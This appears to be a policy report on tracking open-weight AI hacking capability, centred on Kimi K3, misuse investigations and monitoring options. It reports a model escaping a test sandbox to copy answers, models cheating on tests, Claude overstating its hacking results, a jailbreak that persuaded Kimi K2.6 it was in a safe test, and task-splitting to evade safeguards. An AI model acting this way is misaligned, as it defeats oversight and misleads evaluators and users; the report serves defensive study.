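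A developer that has never run a stress test has no results to share. The EU already requires providers of models with systemic risk, including open-weight ones, to carry out and document adversarial testing. The Commission could clarify that this testing must include fine-tuning for harm if anyone can download and retrain the model.

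## Kimi K3: testing and tracking an open-weight model

Kimi K3 is a 2.8-trillion-parameter language model from Moonshot AI, a Beijing company. Moonshot opened it to users on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI tested the model's hacking skills and published their results on 23 July. They had no power to delay the release of the weights, so defenders got four days' notice of what the model could do. Moonshot then published the weights as promised.

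### The joint assessment

UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests the institutes ran. One, ExploitBench, is a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University that contains 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerability and has to turn it into a working attack. It earns credit for milestones, from reproducing a crash to "arbitrary code execution", which lets an attacker take over the target.

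The second test was The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The testers gave K3 a foothold inside the network and let it make ten attempts, each with up to 100 million tokens. The table also includes GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, previously the best open-weight model at hacking.

| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
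| Tasks that reached arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average progress through The Last Ones | Step 17 | Step 11 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | None reported | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

Shen (2026) pointed out in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the institutes did not name the leading US models. They tested those models with the safeguards off, while K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. The table therefore compares what the models can do, but ordinary customers of the American companies get versions that refuse much of this work. For a criminal choosing between K3 and one of those versions, the practical gap is probably smaller than the measured gap between 76.2% and 32.2%.

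The institutes concluded from K3's one complete attack that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if somebody gives it initial access. One success in ten attempts doesn't establish how often it would succeed, since the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If the rate is one in ten and attempts are independent, ten attempts would give a 65% chance of at least one success, about the same as a single attempt by the best closed models. But the simulation had no defenders, so it probably overstates K3's abilities more than those of the stronger models, because K3 would need more attempts and a real company might notice the failures.

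The institutes called the assessment preliminary. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited them to a selection of tests, and their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone. They did not report trying to fine-tune the model for harm, which OpenAI had done with gpt-oss. The weights were not yet public when the institutes published, and UK AISI had said it would test K3 the way it tests other open-weight models once Moonshot released them.

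### How K3 got out of a test environment

In August, K3 left a test environment and reached the internet. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) attributes the finding to Frontier Security, an American cybersecurity firm. Frontier ran the test using benchmark software from UK AISI, though some news coverage described the incident as an escape from a British government test. According to The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026), a configuration mistake had left an internet connection open, and K3 used it to copy the answers instead of solving the task. It did not attack any outside system.

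UK AISI replied that people who use its software are responsible for setting it up safely, according to *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026). Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, said that K3's lack of guardrails made it "a very good hacking model". The incident is weak evidence for his claim, because K3 needed little skill to use an open connection. The joint assessment is much better evidence of K3's ability. The incident is more useful as a warning about test scores. Business Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model escapes testing sandbox* reports that Frontier expects other capable models to find the same shortcut. Testers who rely on public benchmarks therefore need to check how a model got its answers.

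### Counting downloads and altered copies

Anyone has been able to download K3 since its release, and neither institute can tell from its own tests who has. Hugging Face publishes download totals, which give officials some idea of a model's popularity. CAISI used them when it evaluated an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking. A month after release, that model had only 10% as many downloads as DeepSeek R1 had at the same point, and less than 5% as many as gpt-oss.

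A government could use these download totals to decide which models to test first, but they are a poor measure of use. A hosting company can download a model once and serve thousands of customers, while an automated system may download the same file every day. The totals also leave out copies that people share privately, which nobody counts.

Counts of altered copies have similar problems. CBS News found about 8,000 models without refusals on Hugging Face by searching for the word "abliterated". That count covers all models, and nobody appears to have published one for K3 alone. It can include several versions of the same model uploaded by one person, and it misses copies that were never uploaded. Somebody planning a crime has no reason to upload theirs. Peter Garraghan, who founded the AI security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has a version without refusals.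 An attacker needs only one, so if he is right, the number of copies matters less than it seems.

An attacker may not need to change the weights. Mindgard convinced an older model, Kimi K2.6, that it was in a safe test environment, and the model then gave out dangerous information about weapons and attacks. It also helped create a second assistant with even fewer restrictions. Mindgard described the method as simple, and the whole exercise took a week. Mindgard told Moonshot but had received no reply. A fix to Moonshot's own service would not reach downloaded copies.

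K3's size limits who can run it. Its files take up about 1.5 terabytes, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, so very few people have a home computer that could run it at a useful speed. Most users have to rent powerful machines or use a copy hosted by someone else. This makes K3 somewhat easier to trace than a small open-weight model, at least for the companies that rent out the machines. The licence also sets conditions, but criminals can ignore them.

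An institute could learn more by downloading the most popular altered versions and giving each a short hacking test. That would show whether the people altering K3 are only removing refusals or also making it more capable. The tests would not show how people use private copies. For that, governments depend on outside reports, such as CrowdStrike's finding in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

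### The delay between closed and open models

Because nobody can recall an open-weight model, the time before its release is especially valuable. Closed models usually reach a given level of skill first, so a government that tests them can learn early what anyone may later be able to run. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, UK AISI calls the delay before open-weight models catch up "preparation time", because defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix their own weaknesses before attackers have equally capable models without the safeguards.

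UK AISI estimated the delay by matching each open-weight model with an earlier closed model that got similar results. It found a delay of four to seven months for recent models, compared with six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, puts the delay for AI in general at about four months. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi guessed that K3 was about six months behind overall, and at least four.

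K3's result on The Last Ones fits these estimates. Its average of 17 steps is close to the 16 that UK AISI had measured for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, about five months before K3. The table compares K3's result with UK AISI's results for two other open-weight models.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 70 short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.3 months |
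| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | None; worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| Kimi K3 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 5 months |

The five-month figure for K3 is rough. Each average comes from a small number of attempts, and TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that the 32 steps take unequal amounts of work, so a model may be stuck on one for a long time and then pass several quickly. K3 also failed to achieve arbitrary code execution on ExploitBench, which suggests that the delay varies by skill. Clark (2026) noted in *Import AI 465* that GLM-5.2 was 4.3 months behind on short tasks but nearly seven months behind on the long attack.

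A warning of five months is much better than one of four days, but much vaguer. In February, officials could have concluded from Opus 4.6's results that an open-weight model would probably reach the same level by the autumn, but not that it would be K3 or that Moonshot would release it in July. That forecast was enough to justify telling hospitals and utilities to fix their systems, because the fixes would have been worthwhile whichever model came first.

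Governments could get more warning if companies told them about models in internal use. UK AISI counts from the closed model's release, but Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for 42 days before the company announced it. If Anthropic had told governments when that use began, they would have had six more weeks to prepare, a large addition to an expected delay of only four months.

### Why the next delay could be shorter

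Mythos Preview and another closed model, GPT-5.5, showed unusually large gains in hacking ability in April. If open-weight models followed them by four to seven months, the first equivalent would appear between August and November. UK AISI warned against this kind of prediction because it had no evidence on whether open-weight developers could reproduce the April gains.

The early end of that range soon looked plausible. On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) described GLM-5.3 as closing in on the best American models. Less than a month earlier, the institutes had found K3 far behind. However, a news report and a company's announcement are weaker evidence than the institutes' tests.

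Z.ai made GLM-5.3 entirely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. GLM-5.2's weights were public, so another organisation with enough data, skill and computing power could in principle have made similar gains without announcing them. This makes the release dates of official models a seriously flawed measure of lead time. A state could fine-tune K3 privately and have its own version in use months before the next result for a public model appeared.

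K3 may be a good candidate for such treatment. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers a possible reason for its poor hacking scores. Michael Kratsios, the US president's technology adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable, or training K3 on Fable's outputs. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would contain little about hacking. If this is right, K3 lacks hacking practice more than general ability, and someone with suitable training data could supply that practice. The explanation fits the scores, but it is only a hypothesis.

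Cost also affects how much a delay is worth. UK AISI estimated that a 100-million-token attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could make 71 with V4-Pro. The extra attempts won't help if V4-Pro always gets stuck at the same step, but they could make up for a low success rate on easier targets.

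Even an unchanged delay between closed and open models could give defenders less protection. Thezvi wrote that K3 was fewer months behind than earlier open models, "but the months are denser now". If closed models improve faster, a five-month delay means a larger gap in capability, and defenders face a larger jump when it ends. Theft of a closed model's weights would remove the delay altogether.

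### Moonshot removes some hacking skill

On 24 October, Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more post-training, the training that follows a model's main run. Moonshot found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws rose steadily with this extra training, partly because of security material in the general training data and partly because of security tasks the model practised. For the version it planned to release, Moonshot removed security data from both sources but kept ordinary programming tasks.

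Moonshot then compared the two versions on its own benchmark. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the model received a program, its source code and a short hint, and had to achieve arbitrary code execution using recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The version trained with the security data solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the filtered version solved 81.0%. The Indian Express noted that nobody outside the company had verified the results.

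Taken at face value, the filter doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the unfiltered version would succeed in about 54% of single attempts and the filtered version in about 43%. A fourth attempt would raise the filtered version's chance of success to 89%, so an attacker could make up most of the difference by trying once more. Real tasks vary in difficulty, and extra attempts may not help with the hardest ones, but the filter still looks like a modest obstacle.

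The filtered version was also better at hacking than K3, which is already public. Because Moonshot built K3.1 Pro from K3, the unfiltered version's 90.5% is a hint of what others might achieve with K3's weights. They would need a lot of computing power and good training tasks, so the concern is more about states and large companies than lone criminals.

Moonshot said it aims not to release weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It ranked K3.1 Pro behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. As a release rule, this has a weakness similar to that of the comparison with rival models in OpenAI's gpt-oss test. If the best closed models keep improving, the rule permits open-weight models of any strength as long as they arrive three months later. Three months is also shorter than any of the delays UK AISI measured.

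Moonshot still deserves some credit for publishing the comparison, which few developers have done. UK AISI could check much of it by running its own exploit tests on the public weights, but it could not measure the filter's effect without the unfiltered version, which Moonshot has kept private.

### Alibaba's Qwen and the draft export rules

Other Chinese developers have become more cautious too. Tencent reduced the hacking skills of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November. Alibaba launched the latest edition of its flagship Qwen series without releasing the weights, as Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg the same month. Qwen had been one of the world's most downloaded families of open-weight models.

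Ding and Anderson connect these decisions with export rules that the Chinese government proposed on 16 October. The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). It would ban the export of tools that generate malicious software and restrict those that help find vulnerabilities.

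Developers would need a licence to export the weights of the largest models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) says this would apply to a model that took at least 10^26 operations to train, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten on some measure. The compute threshold matches California's, but the largest Chinese training runs have used only about a fifth that much. K3 is well above the parameter threshold. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* describes a narrower rule covering only models trained on "important data", which Chinese regulators define broadly as data that could endanger national security or public safety if leaked.

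The draft leaves room for open-weight models. It exempts technology that is already public, so K3 would stay available. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that a Commerce Ministry spokesperson also promised automatic licences for open-source development, which would let an export go ahead once the developer registers it. ChinaTalk points out that developers may hurry to publish large models before the rules become final. The consultation ran until 15 November, but The News International's *China proposes tighter AI export controls amid US rivalry* reports that the duty to register exports began immediately.

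The ministry said it wanted to keep dangerous technology away from criminals and other non-state groups. ChinaTalk thinks the rules on the largest models are mainly about protecting intellectual property. Alibaba could also have commercial reasons, since open weights have won Chinese companies users at the expense of revenue. Moonshot, a smaller company, can still sell access to K3 while others host it, a Brookings researcher says in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. So Alibaba's decision doesn't necessarily mean the other developers will stop publishing weights.

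### What a closed Chinese model would hide

If Alibaba does not release the weights of its best model, there are no private copies to lose track of. That leaves less that no government can see, because one company has the records.

But that company is in China, and CAISI's announced testing agreements are all with American companies. With a closed Qwen, Western institutes would know less about the model itself, and UK AISI would have to buy access like any other customer. It could struggle to tell whether a low score came from a lack of skill or from a filter. The institutes faced a similar problem in July, when K3's hosting arrangements limited what they could test.

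Internal use would be even harder to see. California can demand a summary from OpenAI, but no Western authority has a comparable power over Alibaba. If an unreleased Chinese model broke into a Western company during training, the victim's own logs might be the only evidence. Beijing would know more about exports, because developers would have to register them. Chinese officials could pass on a warning through the crisis line for advanced AI that the United States and China set up in September, but they would have to choose to use it.

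Withholding the weights is probably still a reasonable tradeoff for a model that is very good at hacking. The government learns less about the model, but thousands of strangers can't run it without supervision. The tradeoff is worse for a model of moderate ability, because the danger is small and outside researchers could learn a lot from the weights.

### The case for open weights

The best example of the benefits of open-weight models is Hugging Face's investigation of the July attack by OpenAI's agents. Its staff first tried closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable, but the safeguards misclassified their work as an attack and blocked it. They then finished the investigation with the help of open-weight models. Those models could also run on Hugging Face's own machines, so the company did not have to send the evidence to an outside developer.

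More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers in a July letter not to prohibit open weights. They accepted that open models carry "real and distinct risks" but argued that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that more people can find and fix flaws when the weights are public. Moonshot makes a similar argument about old software that rarely gets a security review. UK AISI adds that open weights let users keep their data private, adapt a model to their needs, and rely on it without worrying that the provider will change or withdraw it. Some of AISI's own safety research also requires access to weights.

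Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did not sign the letter. He replied a few days later that open weights are at least as likely to hinder the development of safeguards as to help it. He has a commercial interest in closed models, while Nvidia has one in open models because it sells chips to people who run them. On hacking, both sides could be partly right, because defenders and attackers alike gain a tool that won't refuse their requests.

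Closed developers could meet some of the need by giving verified defenders versions with fewer restrictions, as Anthropic does with Mythos Preview. A large company can apply for access in advance, but a small one in the middle of an attack may not have time, and the developer can always refuse. Hugging Face's experience is therefore a strong argument for keeping capable open-weight models available, but a weaker one for publishing each new model as soon as it is ready, because the models that helped Hugging Face in July were already behind the best closed ones.

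## Monitoring use through accounts, cloud providers and victims' reports

Like Hugging Face's investigators, hackers can run open-weight models on their own machines without any developer knowing. With a closed model, the developer handles every request and can usually connect it to an account, even if the name on the account is false. Anthropic used records of requests and accounts to find a Chinese espionage campaign in 2025. A year later, the American security company CrowdStrike had to investigate a similar campaign without such records.

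### GTG-1002: a campaign found in account records

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious use of Claude Code, its coding tool. It found that hackers were trying to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) confirmed a handful of successful break-ins and blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company called GTG-1002.

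The hackers built software that split each attack into small jobs for separate copies of Claude. Scanning a network or testing a password can pass for ordinary security work, and the hackers told Claude they were testing clients' defences. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. The sustained activity eventually triggered detection.

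Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities, so some officials probably knew of the campaign by late September. The public learned of it when Anthropic published a report on 13 November, about two months after detecting the campaign.

Outsiders could check very little of that account. It contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces (such as server addresses) that defenders use to search their own networks. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, criticised the omission. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to get open models regulated out of existence. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected its description of the attack's speed from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second.

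Critics also doubted Anthropic's estimate that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The company inferred this share from the pace and volume of requests to Claude, so it would have missed any work the hackers did by hand or with another model. Claude also exaggerated its successes, for instance by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work, so even Anthropic needed evidence from the victims to know which break-ins were real.

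### Vapor Panda: a campaign found without them

CrowdStrike had been tracking the Chinese hacking group it calls Vapor Panda since 2021, so it already knew some of the group's servers, malware and usual targets. In October 2026, it saw a server linked to the group directing attacks through ARTEX, an open-source hacking harness. The server targeted organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days, according to National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* (2026). ARTEX also leaves traces on victims' machines, such as commands and folder names containing "artx".

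The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike recovered transcripts in which a person instructed the agents in Chinese. It is unclear how the company got the transcripts. They showed a person directing many attacks at once, sometimes at more than 1,500 commands an hour, while a hacker typing by hand typically manages up to 40 an hour.

The evidence showed that the group mainly used DeepSeek's model. But iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that ARTEX can connect to models from many companies and that CrowdStrike could not identify a second commercial model. No one has established where the DeepSeek model ran. Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools* reports that the group may have saved money by running models on its own systems. If so, DeepSeek had no requests to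 inspect. If the group used DeepSeek's online service, the company has the records, but Western officials have no obvious way to demand them.

| | GTG-1002 | Vapor Panda |
|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Claude account records | Attackers' server, transcripts and traces on victims' systems |
| First known date | Detection in mid-September 2025 | Activity from 17 October 2026 |
| Action | Account bans; notices to victims and authorities | Notices to victims and authorities |
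| Public disclosure | 13 November 2025 | 29 October 2026 |
| Organisations targeted | About 30 | More than 200 |
| Confirmed results | A handful of break-ins | Further activity after break-ins at nine organisations |

CrowdStrike published 12 days after the first activity it described, much sooner than Anthropic had. (Korea JoongAng Daily dates the announcement to 4 November, which would make the gap 18 days.) But CrowdStrike could not ban the hackers from DeepSeek's model, and The Vanguard USA reported that the campaign was still active.

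The number of victims is also uncertain. CrowdStrike told the news site CyberScoop that the hackers had compromised about 140 targets, but it had only moderate confidence in the evidence for some of them. CrowdStrike sells security software that records activity on customers' computers, and in one case the operator told the agents to look for Windows machines without that software.

Other discoveries have depended on hackers' mistakes. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* describes a public shared drive on which researchers found thousands of screenshots from a small company that made hacking tools. The screenshots showed the company using ChatGPT during an attack on a think tank. The Taiwanese firm TeamT5 has obtained scripts and logs from other groups, but it cannot always tell which model those groups used.

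### Biological research that has no victim to report it

A hacked company can find traces on its own servers, but work towards a biological weapon may have no victim until somebody releases the pathogen. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September, disclosed five cases in which scientists had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. The company did not name the scientists or claim that they intended harm. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, it also conceded that the cases could not show that anyone would use this help to build a weapon.

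In May, Anthropic's biological filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed research at a military institute to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic investigated and found a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where it does not offer Claude. The platform sent its traffic through the United States to disguise its origin. It also used a zero-data-retention service, under which the provider agrees not to store the content of requests.

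Anthropic banned the accounts it found and notified other AI companies and government authorities, but the operator regained access within days. The platform's developer then changed the platform to send more permissive models the biology questions that Claude would refuse, so no single AI company could see everything the platform's users asked.

The filter did not catch everything. A researcher working on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with two of Anthropic's weaker, less protected models, though the company judged the help mostly clerical. In another case, Opus 5 took about an hour to write a whole grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The filter allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. The request came from the account of a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. The two other cases involved venoms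 and toxins, which scientists also study as possible medicines.

It is often impossible to tell from scientists' questions to an AI model why they are asking. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Even the scientists may not know the purpose of their work. Most of the thousands of researchers in Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, thought they were doing basic or defensive research.

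Governments learned of the chikungunya platform in May because Anthropic chose to tell them. Representative Greg Casar, quoted in Common Dreams, complained that the country is "counting on AI corporations to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction".

### What each observer can see

Anthropic argues that AI companies will increasingly see threats that governments cannot. Its cases support this, but they also show that a developer can easily miss some activity when users go through resellers or can choose among several models.

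| Observer | Can usually see | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of a closed model | Requests, answers, payment details and links between accounts | Customers behind a reseller, work done with other models, and content it has agreed not to keep |
| Cloud provider | Who pays, how many chips they rent and for how long | Which model they run and what they ask it |
| Download hub | Files, uploaders and download totals | Copies passed on elsewhere and what people do with them |
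| Owner of the chips | Everything it runs itself | What its tenants run, if it rents the chips out |
| Victim | Commands, malware and data leaving its own systems | Often the model, and attacks on anyone else |

These observers can learn more by comparing their evidence. In July 2026, Microsoft described how hackers had sent malware to hotel guests through the hotels' Wi-Fi. Anthropic used its own records to link that method to a Russian espionage operation and identify more than 20 organisations the hackers had targeted or planned to target. Microsoft had evidence of the malware, and Anthropic could see some of the planning behind it.

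An account record can also point to the wrong person. One group of criminals stole a company's AI access key and used it for about three weeks to attack others, so their activity appeared under the company's account. Records can misidentify the model too. Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of secretly forwarding some of its customers' requests to Claude. If that is true, investigators who find that a hacker used DeepSeek's online service can't be certain that DeepSeek's model handled all the hacker's requests.

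### Identity checks on cloud customers

People who run large open-weight models often rent the chips, which gives cloud providers a chance to check who they are. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American providers verify the identity of foreign customers. The proposal would also have required providers to report any foreigner they knew was training a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

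President Trump revoked the Biden order behind the rule's AI reporting requirement in January 2025, before the department had finalised the rule. The rule's identity checks rest on an older order from Trump's first term, but they do not appear to have become binding by 2026. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department restrict foreigners' remote use of advanced chips as it restricts exports. Such restrictions would control who can rent chips but would not show officials how approved customers use them.

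Anthropic's experience suggests that determined customers would get around simple checks. The company says operators linked to Alibaba used a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, with disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards, and quickly moved to another pool when Anthropic banned the first. A customer renting whole servers has much larger bills, which are harder to spread among thousands of false names, but a front company with proper paperwork could still pass the checks.

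### How many chips a model needs

The weights of a model with 3 trillion parameters, slightly more than Kimi K3 has, take up 1.5 terabytes at 4 bits (half a byte) per parameter. Nvidia's H200, a chip used in many data centres, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights alone takes at least eleven chips.

The model also needs memory for the text it is processing. Providers commonly rent these chips in servers of eight, so a customer would probably rent two servers, or 16 chips.

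| Parameters | Memory for weights at 4 bits | Minimum number of 141 GB chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3 trillion | 1,500 GB | 11 |
| 1 trillion | 500 GB | 4 |
| 280 billion | 140 GB | 1, with almost no memory left for text |
| 32 billion | 16 GB | 1, with 125 GB to spare |

The model in the last row could be a small one distilled from a larger model. It would also fit on a good home graphics card, so its user could run it without a cloud provider.

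A user could run the largest model on fewer chips by keeping most of its weights in ordinary computer memory, but it would be slow. CrowdStrike estimated that ARTEX's planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens in a single intrusion. At ten tokens a second, that would take more than four years. Much of the text was probably repeated, and a well-designed system can avoid reprocessing it, but people with fast hardware still have an advantage in large attacks. This may be why the researchers NDTV quoted had not recorded an attack using Kimi K3, which they thought was too expensive for hackers to run.

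Monitoring through cloud providers could therefore reach some users of the largest open-weight models. But an order for two servers is small, and many start-ups and university groups place similar ones. A rule designed to catch large training runs would miss these users, because even if each of the eleven chips performed 10^15 operations a second, they would take almost 290 years to reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations. A threshold low enough to catch them would also catch many ordinary customers.

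It may be more useful to watch companies that host open-weight models and charge per request. These hosts could keep the same kinds of records as Anthropic, including accounts and sometimes requests. The records would cover people who use Kimi K3 without renting chips themselves. Hackers could still switch to a host in another country or run the model on their own machines.

Local use can also limit the effect of a ban after a developer catches misuse. Anthropic banned a customer who had used Claude to build a telephone surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The ban stopped his engineering work with Claude, but the platform kept running because it used a model on the agency's own premises.

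### Telling what a computing job is for

A cloud provider could often use power consumption and network traffic to tell whether a customer is training a large model or running a finished one, without reading the customer's data. Training usually keeps many chips busy for long periods, and the chips exchange data in a regular rhythm. When people use a finished model, activity tends to rise and fall with their requests.

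Telling hacking from ordinary programming would be much harder, because in both a model reads text, writes code and runs tools. Traffic to hundreds of unfamiliar networks might be suspicious, but hackers can route it through other servers. A customer can also disguise a training run by mixing it with other work or splitting it among providers. Classifying jobs from outside is still mainly a research idea, and the Californian, New York and European AI laws do not require cloud providers to do it.

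### Records from hubs and chips

Anyone can download an ordinary public model from Hugging Face without opening an account. A developer can require people to log in and share contact details first, which produces a list of names and email addresses, but those who download the model can then pass copies to people who are not on the list. The three AI laws do not require hubs to identify everyone who downloads a model.

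ARTEX shows that withdrawing code after release achieves little. Its developer took the original code down from GitHub in October because of misuse, but iTnews reports that copies still circulate, including a commercial edition. A hub's records might still help officials trace a careless uploader.

Chips can also transmit data about their own location and use. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it was developing optional software to let data-centre owners track the location, power use and activity of their chips. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, proposed compulsory location checks for export-controlled chips. These measures are mostly useful against smuggling. An official could learn that a chip had moved to the wrong country, but the measures would not flag a hacker who bought a dozen chips legally and kept them in a permitted country.

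More detailed reporting would require a way to inspect what a chip's owner runs on it. Buyers would worry that thieves or foreign governments might use it too. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and remote shutdown features in its chips. Nvidia denied that the chips had them.

### Privacy and surveillance

People tell chatbots about their health, their work and their politics. A law that made every provider store these conversations and open them to officials would create a tempting archive for police, spies and thieves. Several governments already want such systems. Anthropic found that two units linked to Iranian security agencies had used Claude to help build a surveillance system whose files recorded people's beliefs and social media accounts. A customer in Mali had removed a warrant requirement from the part of his platform that writes a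 dossier on any phone number.

Monitoring can also expose people who never agreed to it. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded their customers' requests to Claude, while the customers thought they were using Chinese models. The forwarded requests gave Anthropic surveillance footage of a person in China and working passwords for a Russian government database.

False alarms are another problem. Suppose people hold 10 million conversations a day and ten of them are dangerous. A filter that catches all ten but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would raise about 10,000 false alarms a day, so reviewers would have to read about 1,000 innocent conversations for each dangerous one they found.

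Identity checks would be less intrusive if they applied only to people who want the most dangerous capabilities. Anthropic now thinks companies should offer advanced biological capabilities only to trusted users. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, also called for limiting them to trusted researchers, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026). But scientists without a well-known institution behind them might struggle to get approval.

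Zero data retention is a harder case because hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want it, even though the chikungunya platform used it to hide what its users were asking. A provider could keep only a record that its filter had blocked a request, and delete the rest. Investigators would then know which account to look at, but they would have much less evidence to examine.

Privacy-preserving summaries partly address the objection. Anthropic described a system for producing them, Clio, in December 2024. A model writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out personal details, and the system groups similar descriptions. It discards groups that are too small, and staff see summaries of the rest. A government institute could use such summaries to learn, for example, that requests about exploiting software flaws had doubled in three months, without receiving any of the conversations.

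But a dangerous user may be one of only a few people asking about a subject. If the system discarded every group with fewer than 100 accounts, it would probably hide all five of Anthropic's biological cases. Officials could use the summaries to follow broad trends, but they would need the original conversations to investigate a particular attack. A law could require a warrant for each account, which would leave other customers' conversations unread.

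## Whether a warning can come before an incident

Account records and victims' logs mostly help people investigate attacks that have already happened. To prevent one, a developer or an official needs a sign of danger while there is still something to stop. The sign is useful only if it meets four conditions:

1. It appears before the harm.
2. Somebody able to act on it sees it.
3. That person can tell it apart from a false alarm.
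4. Enough time remains to act.

There were many signs before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and several came early enough to leave time to respond. But the public signs did not indicate which company or when, and the specific ones reached only OpenAI staff, who let the tests continue.

### What people knew before July

In December 2025, UK AISI reported that the length of hacking task a model could complete alone was doubling roughly every eight months. It called this an upper bound and told readers not to treat its report as a forecast. By February 2026, the institute had cut its internal estimate to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend too. When UK AISI published the revision in May, it could not tell whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

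A tenfold increase takes about 27 months if the doubling time is eight months, but only about 16 if it is 4.7 months. A hospital that had planned its security upgrades around the eight-month doubling time would have had 11 months less than it thought.

The estimate uses little data, because only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Still, the February figure stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out, and METR's software engineering tests imply a similar rate of 4.2 months. A bigger problem is that the tasks were becoming too easy. Mythos Preview solved all six long tasks on every attempt, so they could no longer measure the limit of its skill.

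UK AISI also had a harder test, a 32-step simulated attack called The Last Ones, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April, its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Because the simulation had no defenders, UK AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks.

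Those results measured skill, but governments also had some evidence about behaviour. By April, CAISI had searched its old test records and found models cheating on coding and hacking tests, in some cases by looking up the answers online. In March, UK AISI introduced a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of their sandboxes.

| Sign | Date | Who had it before the attack |
|---|---|---|
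| Hacking task length doubling about every eight months | December 2025 | Public |
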